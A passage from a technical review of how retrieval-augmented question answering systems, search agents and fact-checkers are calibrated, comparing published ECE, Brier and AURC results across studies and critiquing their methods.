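Suppose the retriever could return only two sets of documents for the Rosenblatt question. Set A has a probability of 0.6, and given set A, the reader assigns "Michio Sugeno" a probability of 0.9. Set B has a probability of 0.4 and doesn't mention the winner, so the reader assigns Sugeno only 0.1. The answer's overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A system that uses only set A and reports the reader's confidence would output 0.9.

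The sum has far too many terms to compute for a real collection, because every possible set of ten passages is a separate term. The possible answers also have to come from a finite list. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested three systems, which get this list in different ways:

- The extractive system reads ten Wikipedia passages and picks a span of text from them. Its candidates are the spans.
- The generative system also reads ten passages but writes its answer freely. The researchers built its candidate set with the method of Jiang and colleagues, keeping the ten most probable spans.
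- The claim system reads five sentences and chooses among FEVER's three verdicts, so it needs no candidate set.

The two question-answering systems take their candidate answers only from the retrieved text. When the retriever misses the answer, as it did for 23% of the Natural Questions test questions, the right answer is usually not among the candidates, and a wrong one can easily get a high score.

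### How Gumbel top-K sampling makes the retriever adjustable

The researchers wanted to fit two temperatures, one for the retriever's scores and one for the reader's. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each temperature slightly to lower the loss. This works for the reader because its probabilities change smoothly with the temperature.

Calibration by gradient descent doesn't work for the retriever's choice of documents. The retriever keeps the K documents with the highest scores. Dividing all the scores by one temperature never changes their order, so the reader model gets the same documents at every temperature. A more flexible correction could change the order, but only in sudden jumps when two documents swap places. In both cases the gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no direction to move in.

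Gumbel top-K sampling replaces the fixed choice of documents with a random one, so the temperature affects which documents the reader receives. For each document, it draws a separate random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and adds −ln(−ln u) to the document's rescaled score. The document with the highest total ranks first. With this noise, each document's chance of ranking first equals its softmax probability. At a temperature of 1, three documents with scores of 2, 1 and 0 rank first in 67%, 24% and 9% of draws. At a temperature of 2, they rank first in 51%, 31% and 19%.

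Picking the document with the highest noisy score is still a discontinuous step, so the method replaces it with a softmax over those scores, which gives every document a weight between 0 and 1. Before the next pick, it adds ln(1 − weight) to each document's score, which sharply lowers the score of any document that already has a large weight. After K rounds, it sums each document's weights. These sums change smoothly with the temperature, so gradient descent can use mistakes in the final answer to adjust the retriever. The researchers began with soft weights and sharpened them during fitting to bring them closer to a real choice of K documents.

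### Correcting the reader, each part, or the whole system

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared three ways to apply a correction. They corrected the reader alone, corrected the retriever and reader separately for their own tasks, or fitted both jointly to the final answer. They did this with temperature scaling and with boosted decision trees, which predicted from the systems' raw scores whether the answer was right. The table shows ECE in percent:

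| System | Correction | Uncorrected | Reader only | Each separately | Jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Temperature scaling | 55.1 | 47.3 | 33.5 | 3.75 |
| Generative | Decision trees | 55.1 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| Extractive | Temperature scaling | 37.1 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| Extractive | Decision trees | 37.1 | 4.7 | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Claim verification | Temperature scaling | 7.0 | 1.4 | 16.4 | 1.2 |
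| Claim verification | Decision trees | 7.0 | 1.7 | 26.7 | 1.0 |

Joint correction had the lowest error in every row. Separate correction was worse than correcting the reader alone in five of the six rows, and on FEVER it was much worse than no correction.

The researchers blame the labels they used to calibrate the retriever. Nobody had marked which passages answer each question, so they counted a passage as relevant if it contained the answer's text. For a question about who won the women's world cup in 2017, the passage "world cup to be held in England" would count as relevant because the answer is "England". A retriever calibrated on such labels estimates the probability that a passage contains the answer's text, which can be much higher than the probability that it supports the answer.

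This explanation fits question answering better than FEVER, where annotators did mark the evidence. Another possible cause on FEVER is the "not enough info" verdict. Claims with this label have no evidence for the retriever to find, so a well-calibrated retriever would have low confidence in its results. Multiplying the reader's confidence by the retriever's would then make the system underconfident in a correct verdict.

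The results with decision trees weaken the case for including the retriever. With temperature scaling on the generative system, joint correction reduced ECE from 47.3% to 3.75%, but with trees the difference was only about one point. The 47.3% is also suspiciously high. The system had ten candidates, so a large enough temperature could have lowered its confidence in every answer to about 10%, and some smaller temperature would have matched its average confidence to its accuracy. The researchers chose the temperature that made the right answers most probable, which may have suited the questions whose right answer was on the list. The poor result may therefore come partly from how they chose the temperature, not only from leaving out the retriever.

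### Ranking, unfamiliar questions and longer inputs

Si and colleagues' objection that a low ECE can hide uninformative scores applies here too. Dhuliawala and colleagues also reported AURC (lower is better):

| System | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Decision trees | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | 53.6 | 44.9 | 39.1 | 22.3 |
| Extractive | 47.4 | 43.7 | 44.2 | 26.7 |
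| Claim verification | 11.0 | 11.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

On FEVER, temperature scaling nearly eliminated the calibration error but barely changed the ranking of the verdicts. The trees removed about 90% of the avoidable area, but only 15% for the extractive system, even though its ECE was about 3%. A developer who wanted to withhold that system's wrong answers would still have had to withhold many right ones.

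The corrections still worked fairly well on unfamiliar questions. The researchers fitted them on Natural Questions and tested the generative system on mixtures with increasing shares of TriviaQA questions. The uncorrected system's AURC got much worse as that share grew, while the corrected versions' AURC stayed steady.

The simpler methods were also less affected by adding documents. When the extractive system read 50 passages instead of 10, ECE stayed at 3.0% with temperature scaling but rose from 3.0% to 5.1% with the trees. The trees take the scores of all the documents as input, so a longer list makes them more likely to fit noise.

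### Questions that have no answer

The retriever's confidence helps in some of the researchers' examples. For the user query "who do you think you are book pdf", which isn't a question, the reader had a confidence of 0.97 in the answer "entertainer". The retriever gave the answer's passage only 0.08, so the product of the two confidences was 0.08 even without a correction.

A false premise is harder to catch. For "what harry potter movie came out in 2008", the retriever found a passage about *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, which came out in 2009. No film in the series came out in 2008, but the passage was on the right topic and both parts were confident:

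0.99 (reader) × 0.79 (retriever) = 0.78

Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.98 × 0.54 = 0.53, and the trees lowered it to 0.31. Most of the reduction from temperature scaling came from the retriever's factor. But the temperatures are the same for every question, so temperature scaling did not detect the false premise and would have lowered the score of a good answer with the same raw scores by just as much.

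The trees also lowered confidence in both right and wrong answers. On generative answering, they cut confidence in wrong answers by 46% and in right answers by 38%. If a wrong answer and a right one both started at 0.80, they would end at 0.43 and 0.50. This corrects general overconfidence but gives a user little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Irrelevant and contradictory passages

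A language model that reads search results and states its confidence has to judge how good the results are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how well four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters do this. Given three Wikipedia passages from an ordinary retriever, the models had average ECEs between 0.41 and 0.58 on four question sets.

To find the cause, the researchers gave two of the models a passage that contained the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the unhelpful passages. Each was either irrelevant to the question, on the right topic but without the answer, or in support of a wrong answer.

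Irrelevant and merely related passages raised the models' average confidence, although neither kind supported the answer. Contradictory passages hurt calibration most. The models picked one side of the contradiction and stayed about as confident as they were with the good passage alone, so the higher ECE must have come mainly from a drop in accuracy.

Liu and colleagues then wrote three rules for how a model should treat its passages:

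- If passages contradict each other, the answer and confidence should be what they would have been with no passages.
- Irrelevant passages should change nothing.
- If no passage helps, the model should answer from memory.

They had each model write several responses to questions from HotpotQA, judging the usefulness of every passage before answering. They kept responses that judged the passages correctly and followed the rules, and then selected the response whose confidence best matched the grade of its answer. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 of these responses gave the following average ECEs with a real retriever:

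| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.472 | 0.318 | 0.193 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.517 | 0.336 | 0.306 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.548 | 0.531 | 0.415 |

For Qwen2.5, most of the improvement came from putting the rules in the prompt, which any developer can do. After fine-tuning, AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.812 for Llama but hardly changed for the DeepSeek model based on Llama. Training on the answers and confidence scores without the passage judgments was less effective for all four models, and for both DeepSeek models it produced worse calibration than the ordinary prompt did.

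The remaining errors are large, possibly because of how the researchers selected responses. If a model answers a hard question correctly once in ten attempts, the selection favours that answer with high confidence, which trains the model to assign high confidence to a lucky guess. The rule of going back to memory when passages contradict each other is also debatable. People often search because the model's memory may be out of date, and one of the conflicting passages may come from a much better source. The rule avoids unjustified confidence in the passages, but it discards evidence that could settle the question.

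### A reward based on token probabilities

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models that read retrieved passages. The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus half the squared gap between the model's confidence and the answer's grade. Confidence is the average probability of the answer's tokens. The model may also decline to answer, which earns a higher reward when its other attempts at the same question were mostly wrong.

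The researchers tested this on two models that read five Wikipedia passages per question:

| Model | Stage | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before training | 0.318 | 0.147 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3 8B | After training | 0.193 | 0.133 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 0.444 | 0.239 | 0.513 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After training | 0.266 | 0.172 | 0.338 |

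Average ECE fell by 30.8%, but this measure covers only the questions the model chose to answer. Other figures from Zhang and colleagues imply that Llama answered about 64% of Natural Questions with prompting alone and 39% after training. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 69%. That rise is more than twice the fall in ECE in percentage points, so if Llama was overconfident at every level, its average confidence must have increased. The lower ECE therefore seems to come from declining hard questions rather than from lower confidence in wrong answers.

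### Search raises confidence in wrong answers

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a model with and without search on the same questions. They used Qwen2.5-3B in three versions. One answered from memory, one could search when prompted, and one had learned to search through reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. To measure overconfidence, the researchers took the questions that all three versions got wrong and averaged the stated confidence:

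| Version | Natural Questions: accuracy | Confidence when wrong | HotpotQA: accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 15.5% | 0.879 | 18.7% | 0.859 |
| Prompted to search | 34.3% | 0.901 | 22.4% | 0.911 |
| Trained to search | 43.1% | 0.948 | 27.4% | 0.967 |

The effect was the opposite on maths problems, where the model could run Python code instead of searching. On the 2024 AIME, its confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.968 without code to 0.868 after training to use it.

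Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search returns results whether or not they answer the question. Those results usually share words with the question, so the model can mistake them for support. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the subject matter of the questions along with the tool. Prompting the model to use code also cut its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.2% to 4.4%, and frequent failures of that kind might lower its confidence for reasons unrelated to code in general.

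Search can raise confidence in wrong answers without making overall calibration worse. On Natural Questions, search nearly tripled accuracy, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy could still have shrunk. This may be why published results seem to conflict. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested agents that forecast events, found that search helped with economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful for politics, science and technology. It also cites an earlier study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions.

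### Training search agents to report lower confidence

As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues changed the reward for training search agents. They first tried RLCR, Damani and colleagues' method, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer. It gave a low ECE of 0.091 on Natural Questions, but Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Under RLCR, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of being right earns only 0.04 more on average than a deliberately wrong answer, so the reward does little to encourage the model to search for a better answer.

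Their replacement, called MSCR, keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart. If q is the stated confidence:

- a right answer earns 1 + b × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- a wrong answer earns −c × q²

A right answer earns at least 1, and a wrong answer earns at most 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of bp / (bp + c(1 − p)). This equals p only when the weights b and c are equal. If b is twice c, the model should state 67% for an answer with an even chance of being right. With both weights at 1, the expected reward is p + p², so the attempt with a 20% chance of being right now earns 0.24 on average.

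The next table compares agents trained only to answer correctly with agents trained using MSCR. The last column shows the Brier score the MSCR agent would get if it always reported a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

| Model | Test set | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, MSCR | Brier, MSCR | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions | 0.528 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.248 |
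| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.363 | 0.238 | 0.255 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-4B | Natural Questions | 0.452 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SimpleQA Verified | 0.610 | 0.192 | 0.191 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleQA Verified | 0.441 | 0.150 | 0.156 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA Verified | 0.287 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.243 |

ECE fell in every row with almost no loss of accuracy. AUROC also rose in every row, which rescaling the scores could not have done. But on Natural Questions, which supplied part of the training data, the trained agents still did worse than a constant score. The Brier score and ECE are nearly equal throughout, as happens when almost every confidence is close to 0 or 1. These agents seem to have learned to sort answers into "sure" and "not sure" without giving useful probabilities in between.

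Xuan and colleagues also compared MSCR with temperature scaling, but they fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to graded answers. A fitted temperature would probably have reduced ECE much further, so the comparison doesn't show that training lowers ECE more effectively. MSCR still gave better calibration than the correctness reward when the agents used live web search. They had trained with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and switching to a commercial search service raised their accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from about 40% to between 71% and 85%.

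### The same agents with a weak and a strong retriever

The best evidence on how much retrieval quality matters for larger models comes from BrowseComp-Plus. Chen and colleagues took 830 questions that require many searches and built a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, including the evidence for every question. They ran each agent once with BM25, a traditional method based on matching words, and once with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much stronger retriever that compares meanings. They measured calibration error in the same way as Humanity's Last Exam:

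| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, stronger retriever | Calibration error, BM25 | Calibration error, stronger retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 69.0 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 22.0 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 51.6 | 44.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 46.5 | 40.3 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 12.6 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 13.5 | 9.1 |
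| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 57.4 | 59.8 |

The stronger retriever lowered calibration error for seven of the nine agents that stated a confidence. The exceptions were o3 and Qwen3-32B, which rarely searched more than once.

Nearly all of GPT-4.1's mistakes came from failing to find evidence. When given all the evidence documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. With BM25, it found only 16% of those documents. Its stated confidence should have dropped sharply when the evidence was missing, but it remained far too high.

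Reading more text had a similar effect. Search results normally showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, but its calibration error stayed at about 54 points, so its confidence must have risen by roughly as much as its accuracy. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise cites a survey which found that an agent's stated confidence becomes inflated as it accumulates more text.

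More reasoning did not reliably reduce calibration error. Chen and colleagues report that the error tends to fall as reasoning effort increases, and with the stronger retriever, gpt-oss-20B's error fell from 36.3 at low effort to 27.8 at high effort. But gpt-oss-120B's error fell only from 41.0 to 40.3 with that retriever, and it rose from 43.6 to 46.5 with BM25.

### Ranking on harder searches

Search agents' confidence scores are often more useful for ranking answers than as probabilities. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b on the original BrowseComp benchmark with live web search. At most 53% of answers with a stated confidence of 90% to 94% were right. Almost no answers below 70% confidence were right, while accuracy above 95% confidence was more than double the overall average.

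Their prompt may have contributed to the overconfidence. It told the agents to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one.

BrowseComp has since become too easy for the best models, some of which exceed 90% accuracy. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoHoSearch*, therefore built 544 harder questions from links between little-known Wikipedia pages. Calibration was poor for all eleven models they tested, but the models differed widely:

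| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7% | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.0% | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.3% | 35 |

Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 31, so its average stated confidence can have been at most about 47%. Gemini had similar accuracy but more than twice the calibration error. These figures are rough because some models didn't state their confidence in some responses. Annotators also couldn't rule out that another answer was right for 29% of the questions, so some confident answers marked wrong may be correct.

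DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only about 9% of the questions correctly in a single attempt, but its confidence still helped to pick out right answers. When it answered each question 16 times, choosing its most confident answer raised accuracy to 24.6%. At least one of the 16 answers was right for 38.3% of the questions. Zhao and colleagues found that choosing by confidence also beat majority voting, probably because wrong answers often outnumber right ones on questions this hard.

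### Does retrieval quality have to enter the score?

The 2022 experiments suggested that a confidence score should reflect how well retrieval went. Results from search agents support this, since most of GPT-4.1's mistakes came from missing evidence and its confidence didn't fall enough to account for it. However, the score doesn't necessarily need a separate probability from the retriever. A language model can read the passages, and Liu and colleagues improved calibration by training models to judge them. MSCR lowered ECE using only the grade of the final answer, with no measure of retrieval quality.

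Separate scores for each step would also be hard to combine. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating every step of an agent's work doesn't calibrate the final result. Suppose a search and a reading step each succeed 80% of the time, and the answer is right only if both succeed. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.64, which is correct if the failures are independent. But the answer is right 80% of the time if both steps fail on the same questions, and 60% of the time if they never fail on the same question. The same problem made separate correction unreliable in 2022, and an agent that takes dozens of steps has many more ways to run into it.

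Updating the confidence during the search doesn't necessarily help either. The agent in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) has an extra output that estimates, after every search and reading step, how well the evidence supports its current conclusion. On a set of research questions, it had a normalised ECE of 0.34, only slightly better than the 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, agents' stated confidence during a task didn't consistently beat a simple estimate based on the number of steps taken so far. Combining all the steps in one calibration figure also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

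Developers should fit the correction to the complete system's final answers, which is the part of the 2022 result that holds up best. For a search agent, the inputs to a Platt curve or a set of decision trees could include the stated confidence, the retriever's top score, the number of searches, and whether the passages agree. None of the agent studies here compared such a correction with one based on stated confidence alone, so it's unclear how much the extra information would add. Developers should also refit the correction whenever they change the retriever, because that change alone moved GPT-4.1's calibration error by 14 points.

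## Verifying claims one at a time

A claim submitted for checking is easier to score than an open question in one respect, because there are only a few fixed verdicts. But the system still has to find the evidence, and before checking a long answer, it must split the answer into individual claims.

### When "not enough information" is the right verdict

"Not enough information" can have a high confidence score like any other verdict. Suppose a system checks two claims about Michio Sugeno. The first is that Sugeno played the violin as a child. The system reads everything its collection holds on Sugeno and finds no mention of music. The second is about a research project, and the only relevant passage is hard to interpret. The probabilities, which are invented, might be:

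| Claim | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Research project | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The system assigns near certainty to its prediction that evidence for the violin claim is missing. For the research project claim, it predicts "supported" with a confidence of only 0.45. Searching the same collection again would be pointless for the violin claim, but a careful human reader might settle the research project claim.

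Some systems merge the two situations. The fact-checker in *Trust but Verify* (2026) changes any verdict with a confidence below 0.6 to "not enough information". For the research project, it would replace a verdict with a 45% chance of being right with one that has a 20% chance. If the probabilities are calibrated, this change cannot raise expected accuracy, because the original verdict was already the most probable one. A developer who wants to withhold low-confidence verdicts should add a separate output, such as "no verdict".

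Confidence in a "not enough information" label also depends on whether the label refers to the retrieved text or the whole collection. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) applies it to the retrieved text, counting the label as correct if the retriever failed to return the matching fact-check article. If the label refers to the whole collection, the confidence score has to allow for a failed search. Suppose the collection can settle 70 of 100 claims, and the retriever finds the evidence for 80% of those 70. The reader then sees no useful evidence for 44 claims, because the collection has none for 30 and the retriever missed it for 14. Even if the reader never misinterprets a passage, its "not enough information" answers would be correct for only 30 of those 44 claims, or 68%.

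*Veri-R1* (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models and found that "supported" and "refuted" verdicts were more often right when their probabilities were higher. This did not hold consistently for "not enough information", so confidence in that verdict is a poor guide to whether it is right.

A verdict of "not enough information" also does not reliably show that evidence is missing. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model 293 claims and small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. The system wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that were labelled supported or refuted. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of these claims. It declined to decide on 15 of them and reached a verdict on the other 18, which the system's own validation rules then overturned.

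One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found the sentence that refutes this and concluded that the claim was false, but it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed "supported".

Systems also make the opposite mistake, reaching a verdict without relevant evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), the same team removed the relevant evidence from 300 real-world claims and left only unrelated passages. The systems still reached a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since a model can have learned the answer in training.

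Models also differ in how readily they choose "not enough information", and their size does not predict which will choose it more often. When given the evidence, a 27-billion-parameter model got 156 of the 300 claims right and a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family got 186, because the larger model chose that label far more often. *Veri-R1* found the reverse among smaller models, with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions less likely to choose it than the 3-billion-parameter ones.

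Evaluators should therefore measure calibration separately for each verdict, even when there are only two. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tests a verifier that outputs the probability that a claim is supported. The verifier's Brier score was 0.153 and its ECE was 0.099, but 29% of the claims to which it gave a probability of about 0.05 were in fact supported. For those claims, a verdict of "not supported" would have been right about 71% of the time, rather than the 95% that the probability implied.

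### A full system, from search to abstention

Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, describe a fact-checker with a separate component for each stage:

1. **Retrieval.** One retriever matches words and another compares meanings. Each returns up to 200 Wikipedia paragraphs. The system rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, takes a weighted average, and keeps the best 24 paragraphs.
2. **Candidate verdicts.** An 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes 16 candidates, each with a verdict ("true", "false" or "uncertain"), a short reason and citations. Every candidate uses a different random selection of 16 paragraphs.
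3. **Verification.** An entailment model compares the claim with each paragraph, and a formula combines the results into a verifier score.
4. **Calibration.** A logistic regression, which is Platt scaling with several inputs, estimates the probability that the verdict is right. Its inputs include the verifier score, the share of candidates with the same verdict, the token probabilities and the length of the reason.
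5. **Decision.** The system takes the candidate with the highest probability. It outputs "uncertain" instead if that probability is below 0.60 or the verifier score is below 0.55.

The researchers fitted the regression on 10,000 claims from VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with sentences from Wikipedia's revision history. They then tested the system on FEVER:

| System | Accuracy | Brier | ECE |
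|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 74.5% | 0.095 | 0.014 |
| R2VC without calibration | 77.5% | 0.161 | 0.031 |
| Full R2VC | 84.7% | 0.083 | 0.0125 |

Calibration raises accuracy here because the system also uses the fitted probability to choose between candidates and to decide when to switch to "uncertain". The full system's Brier score is better than the 0.130 that a constant confidence score would get at this accuracy. Dhuliawala and colleagues had already reached an ECE of about 1% on FEVER in 2022, so the system's low ECE is not new.

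The full system's apparent improvement over the language model alone is uncertain. On the Brier score corrected for accuracy, where a constant confidence score gets 0 and higher is better, the full system gets 0.36 and the language model alone gets 0.50. An appendix gives a different Brier score for the full system, 0.10, which would lower its corrected score from 0.36 to 0.23.

Other figures in the paper contradict each other. On VitaminC, the main results list an accuracy of 99.78% and an ECE of 0.0077. These imply an average confidence of at least 99%, which would keep the Brier score below about 0.013, but the paper reports 0.073. Several tables in the appendix are marked as containing placeholder values.

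The printed verifier score is a problem as well:

score = 0.6E + 0.2C − 0.3 × max(0, D − E) + 0.1L + 0.1A − 0.1(1 − S)

E is the strongest entailment between any paragraph and the claim, C is the average of the six strongest, and D is the strongest contradiction. L measures whether the candidate's verdict agrees with the entailment model's, A measures whether its citations point to the best paragraphs, and S measures how closely the claim's words and numbers match a paragraph. A true claim with E = 0.95, C = 0.60, D = 0.02 and the maximum L, A and S scores 0.89. A false claim that a paragraph clearly contradicts, with E and C at 0.05 and D at 0.95, scores −0.03. The system requires a score of 0.55, so it would change almost every well-founded "false" verdict to "uncertain". This seems inconsistent with 84.7% accuracy, so the program that produced the results probably works differently.

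The design is still a useful template. Dixit and Pandey examined 250 mistakes by hand and found that retrieval failures were the most common kind and had the highest confidence. Typically the retriever had returned a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. The entailment model can find a perfect match between a claim and the wrong person's biography, and none of the regression's inputs would reveal the mix-up. The system's confidence was much lower when the evidence was thin or ambiguous.

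Better retrieval might not help much, though. When the researchers supplied the correct documents, accuracy rose only to 86.8%. They also chose the 250 mistakes to cover every confidence level and label, so the proportions may not hold for the system's mistakes overall.

### Six claims without a verdict

A fact-checker can also decide for itself when to abstain, with no fitted probability. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested this with GPT-5.4 on 95 claims. The model could search the web and academic papers and run code, for up to eight rounds, before answering "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain" with a confidence score. (Yang abbreviates the method's name to ECE, which here means only expected calibration error.)

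| Method | Right, all claims | Right, when answered | ECE | Brier | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Web search, always answers | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Selective method | 91.6% | 97.8% | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.018 |

The selective method declined six claims and got two of the other 89 wrong. Plain web search also got two wrong, but it answered all 95, so it was right on at least four of the six the selective method declined. Abstaining therefore lost four to six correct verdicts without reducing the number of mistakes. Both methods made so few mistakes that a larger test could easily give a different result.

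The selective method's worse calibration comes partly from the scoring. The ECE calculation counts "uncertain" as a wrong answer, so a model that was 90% sure the evidence was inadequate would be scored the same as one that was 90% sure of a false verdict. For the Brier score, Yang treats "uncertain" as a 50% probability that the claim is true, so each of the six "uncertain" claims adds 0.25 to the total before averaging. On the other 89 claims, the score works out to about 0.024, close to that of plain search.

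Frequent abstention can greatly reduce the share of claims a model classifies correctly. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must cover only the claims it classified, which means it was correct on about 42% of the full set. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an accuracy of 62.7% but declined only 10.4% of the claims, so it was correct on about 56% of the full set.

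### Scoring a claim without searching

Searching for every claim is slow and expensive, so some methods first estimate the model's confidence without searching. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals. The first is usually the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false". For the second, the model explains the claim several times assuming it is true and several times assuming it is false, and an entailment model measures how much the explanations contradict each other. If the model has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital, its explanations of the claim that Sydney is the capital will mention Canberra under either assumption.

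The combined score had a lower ECE than stated confidence on three datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, ECE fell from 23.5% to 12.9%. But the first signal, the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false", is not the probability that the verdict is right. If a calibrated model assigns 0.7 to "true" and 0.3 to "false", its verdict is right 70% of the time, but the gap is 0.4. Using the gap lowers most scores, and that alone would reduce the ECE of an overconfident model.

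Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, reverse the question. Instead of asking the model whether a claim is true, they measure how probable the claim's text is after a prompt that introduces a true statement (q₁) and after one that introduces a false statement (q₀). Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability:

P(true | claim) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log q₁ − log q₀ + log(π / (1 − π)))))

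Here π is the share of claims expected to be true. The subtraction removes anything that affects both probabilities equally, such as a rare surname that makes a claim improbable after either prompt.

Suppose the average log probability per token is −2.1 after the "true" prompt and −2.5 after the "false" one. If half of all claims are true, the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.60. Strictly, Bayes' rule uses the total log probability over all tokens. For a ten-token claim, the totals would differ by 4 and the score would be 0.98. Srey and colleagues use the average, which keeps the scores closer to 0.5.

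They tested the method on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 14 billion parameters:

| Language | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.231 | 0.778 |
| Spanish | 0.140 | 0.238 | 0.731 |
| German | 0.121 | 0.240 | 0.708 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.246 | 0.601 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.248 | 0.581 |
| Average of all eight | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 |

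ECE was lowest in Hindi and Thai, where the scores were worst at separating true statements from false ones. The models had little basis for judging statements in those languages, so most scores stayed near 0.5. When half the statements are true, a constant score of 0.5 has an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. Even in English, the Brier score was only slightly below 0.25.

A version of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" ranked the statements about equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.694, but its average ECE was 0.206. The contrastive method had the lowest average ECE of the ten methods tested, but only because of its results in Hindi and Thai. In the other six languages, a simple score based on the probability of the text had a lower ECE.

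The method also needs a good estimate of π. When the researchers kept π at one half but varied the share of true statements from 10% to 90%, ECE rose as high as 0.4. With the correct π, it fell as low as 0.04. People may submit mostly doubtful claims for checking, so a developer would have to grade a sample first to estimate π.

To improve performance in languages where the models did worse, Srey and colleagues fine-tuned them so that the difference log q₁ − log q₀ for a translated claim matched the difference for its English original. This training requires translations but no true-or-false labels in the new language. For one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English.

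### Splitting a long answer into claims

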